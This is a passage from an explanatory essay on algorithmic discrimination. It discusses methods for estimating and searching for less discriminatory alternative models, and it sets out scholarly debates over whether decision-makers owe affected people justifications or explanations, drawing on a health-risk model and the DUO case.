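For example, suppose the small models have an error of 0.50 at a gap of 0.15 and 0.52 at a gap of 0.05. The formula implies that models as large as the employer's would have errors 0.06 lower, which is 0.44 and 0.46. If the employer's model has an error of 0.46 and a gap of 0.15, the claimant can argue that an equally accurate model with a gap of 0.05 should exist.

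The evidence that this works is still thin. Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, with 10,000 invented people and 20 inputs. They trained three models for each of 100 values of λ, far more than seven. One set of constants fitted the frontiers for several model sizes reasonably well, but fitting known frontiers is easier than predicting a large model's frontier from small models alone. They also found that quite different constants could fit about equally well.

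The mathematical proof also assumes that the other inputs contain no information about group membership and that the model may use membership directly. An employer could then remove the gap completely by deleting one input. Most real disputes concern proxies, where deleting one input would not remove the gap completely. Encouragingly, the formula still fitted well when the experiments dropped the assumption. An alternative model that used group membership to score people could itself be disparate treatment, so claimants would have to exclude such models from the search.

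Cen and colleagues cover one measure of disparity and one of error. They acknowledge that a court may insist on seeing an actual alternative, but they hope that the estimate would then at least help persuade a judge to give the claimant access to the employer's model or data.

### Who should search, and for what

Other researchers have tried to find less discriminatory alternatives directly. Cen and colleagues describe a method by Talia Gillis, Vincent Meursault and Berk Ustun that searches, among models that meet a minimum level of performance, for the one with the smallest difference in error rates between groups. It suits models with a limited set of inputs, such as scorecards, better than systems that process text or video. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so an exact search generally becomes impractical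 as the problem grows. They also warn that a model may be less discriminatory only on the data used to find it. A claimant should therefore test any alternative on records of people who were not in that data.

Because of these difficulties, Emily Black and co-authors argue that companies should have to make a reasonable search before using a model. This would give the work to the side that already has the data and staff. A company can make a large improvement without finding the best possible model. The developer of the health software did so by changing one target variable.

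That case also shows how a search can miss the best alternative. The model that predicted chronic conditions was the worst of the three at finding expensive patients, with 12.1% of costs in its top group compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A search that required equal accuracy in predicting cost might have rejected it. People have to agree on what the organisation is trying to achieve before they can decide whether an alternative is equally good.

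### What decision-makers owe to the people they judge

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about who is entitled to a justification and what it should contain. In *Explanation < Justification*, Talia Gillis and Josh Simons want institutions to justify their design choices to "empowered regulators or other forms of public oversight bodies" (quoted in Strandburg). They reject the common idea that an organisation justifies its model by explaining it to each person affected.

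The health model supports their view. A patient with a perfect explanation of her own score could not have discovered that Black patients with that score were sicker than white patients, but a regulator with access to the records could have. The proposal's weakness is that regulators can stop asking for justifications. American agencies have given up most of their work on disparate impact since 2025, so people who could get a justification only through those agencies would now get very little.

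In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", her term for the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. For this, they need to know the rules beforehand so that they can plan, and to understand a decision afterwards so that they can challenge a mistake.

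Oversight by regulators is not enough, partly because officials examining averages don't know the facts that a person could give in response to an explanation. Suppose a patient learned that her score was low because her past care had cost little. She could reply that she had put off treatment because she could not take time off work, and her doctor might then recommend her for the program. But a right to an explanation does less for someone who has no realistic way to respond, and it doesn't reveal a pattern across a group. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg object in *No Right to an Explanation* that the most plausible versions of such a right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or harmful on the whole. Their objection has most force for complex models that nobody can explain accurately, and less for facts that an organisation can easily state, such as the target variable and the cut-off.

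In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs. Roughly, a bank should have good grounds for thinking the facts it relies on are relevant to the loan, and should give them appropriate weight. If it follows the score of a model it does not understand, it may be unable to tell whether it has met either requirement.

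One reply is that a well-tested prediction is itself good grounds for a decision. The bioethicist Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors often prescribe effective treatments without knowing how they work, and few people think this wrongs the patient. The comparison holds best when the test measures what matters to the person, as when a drug trial records who recovers. The health software had passed tests of how well it predicted spending, but a hospital could learn much less from those tests about who needed a nurse.

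Duties of consideration also apply to rules that anyone can read. Even if DUO had explained every student's score in full, it would still have had no good reason to count age, which was not significantly related to misuse in its random samples.
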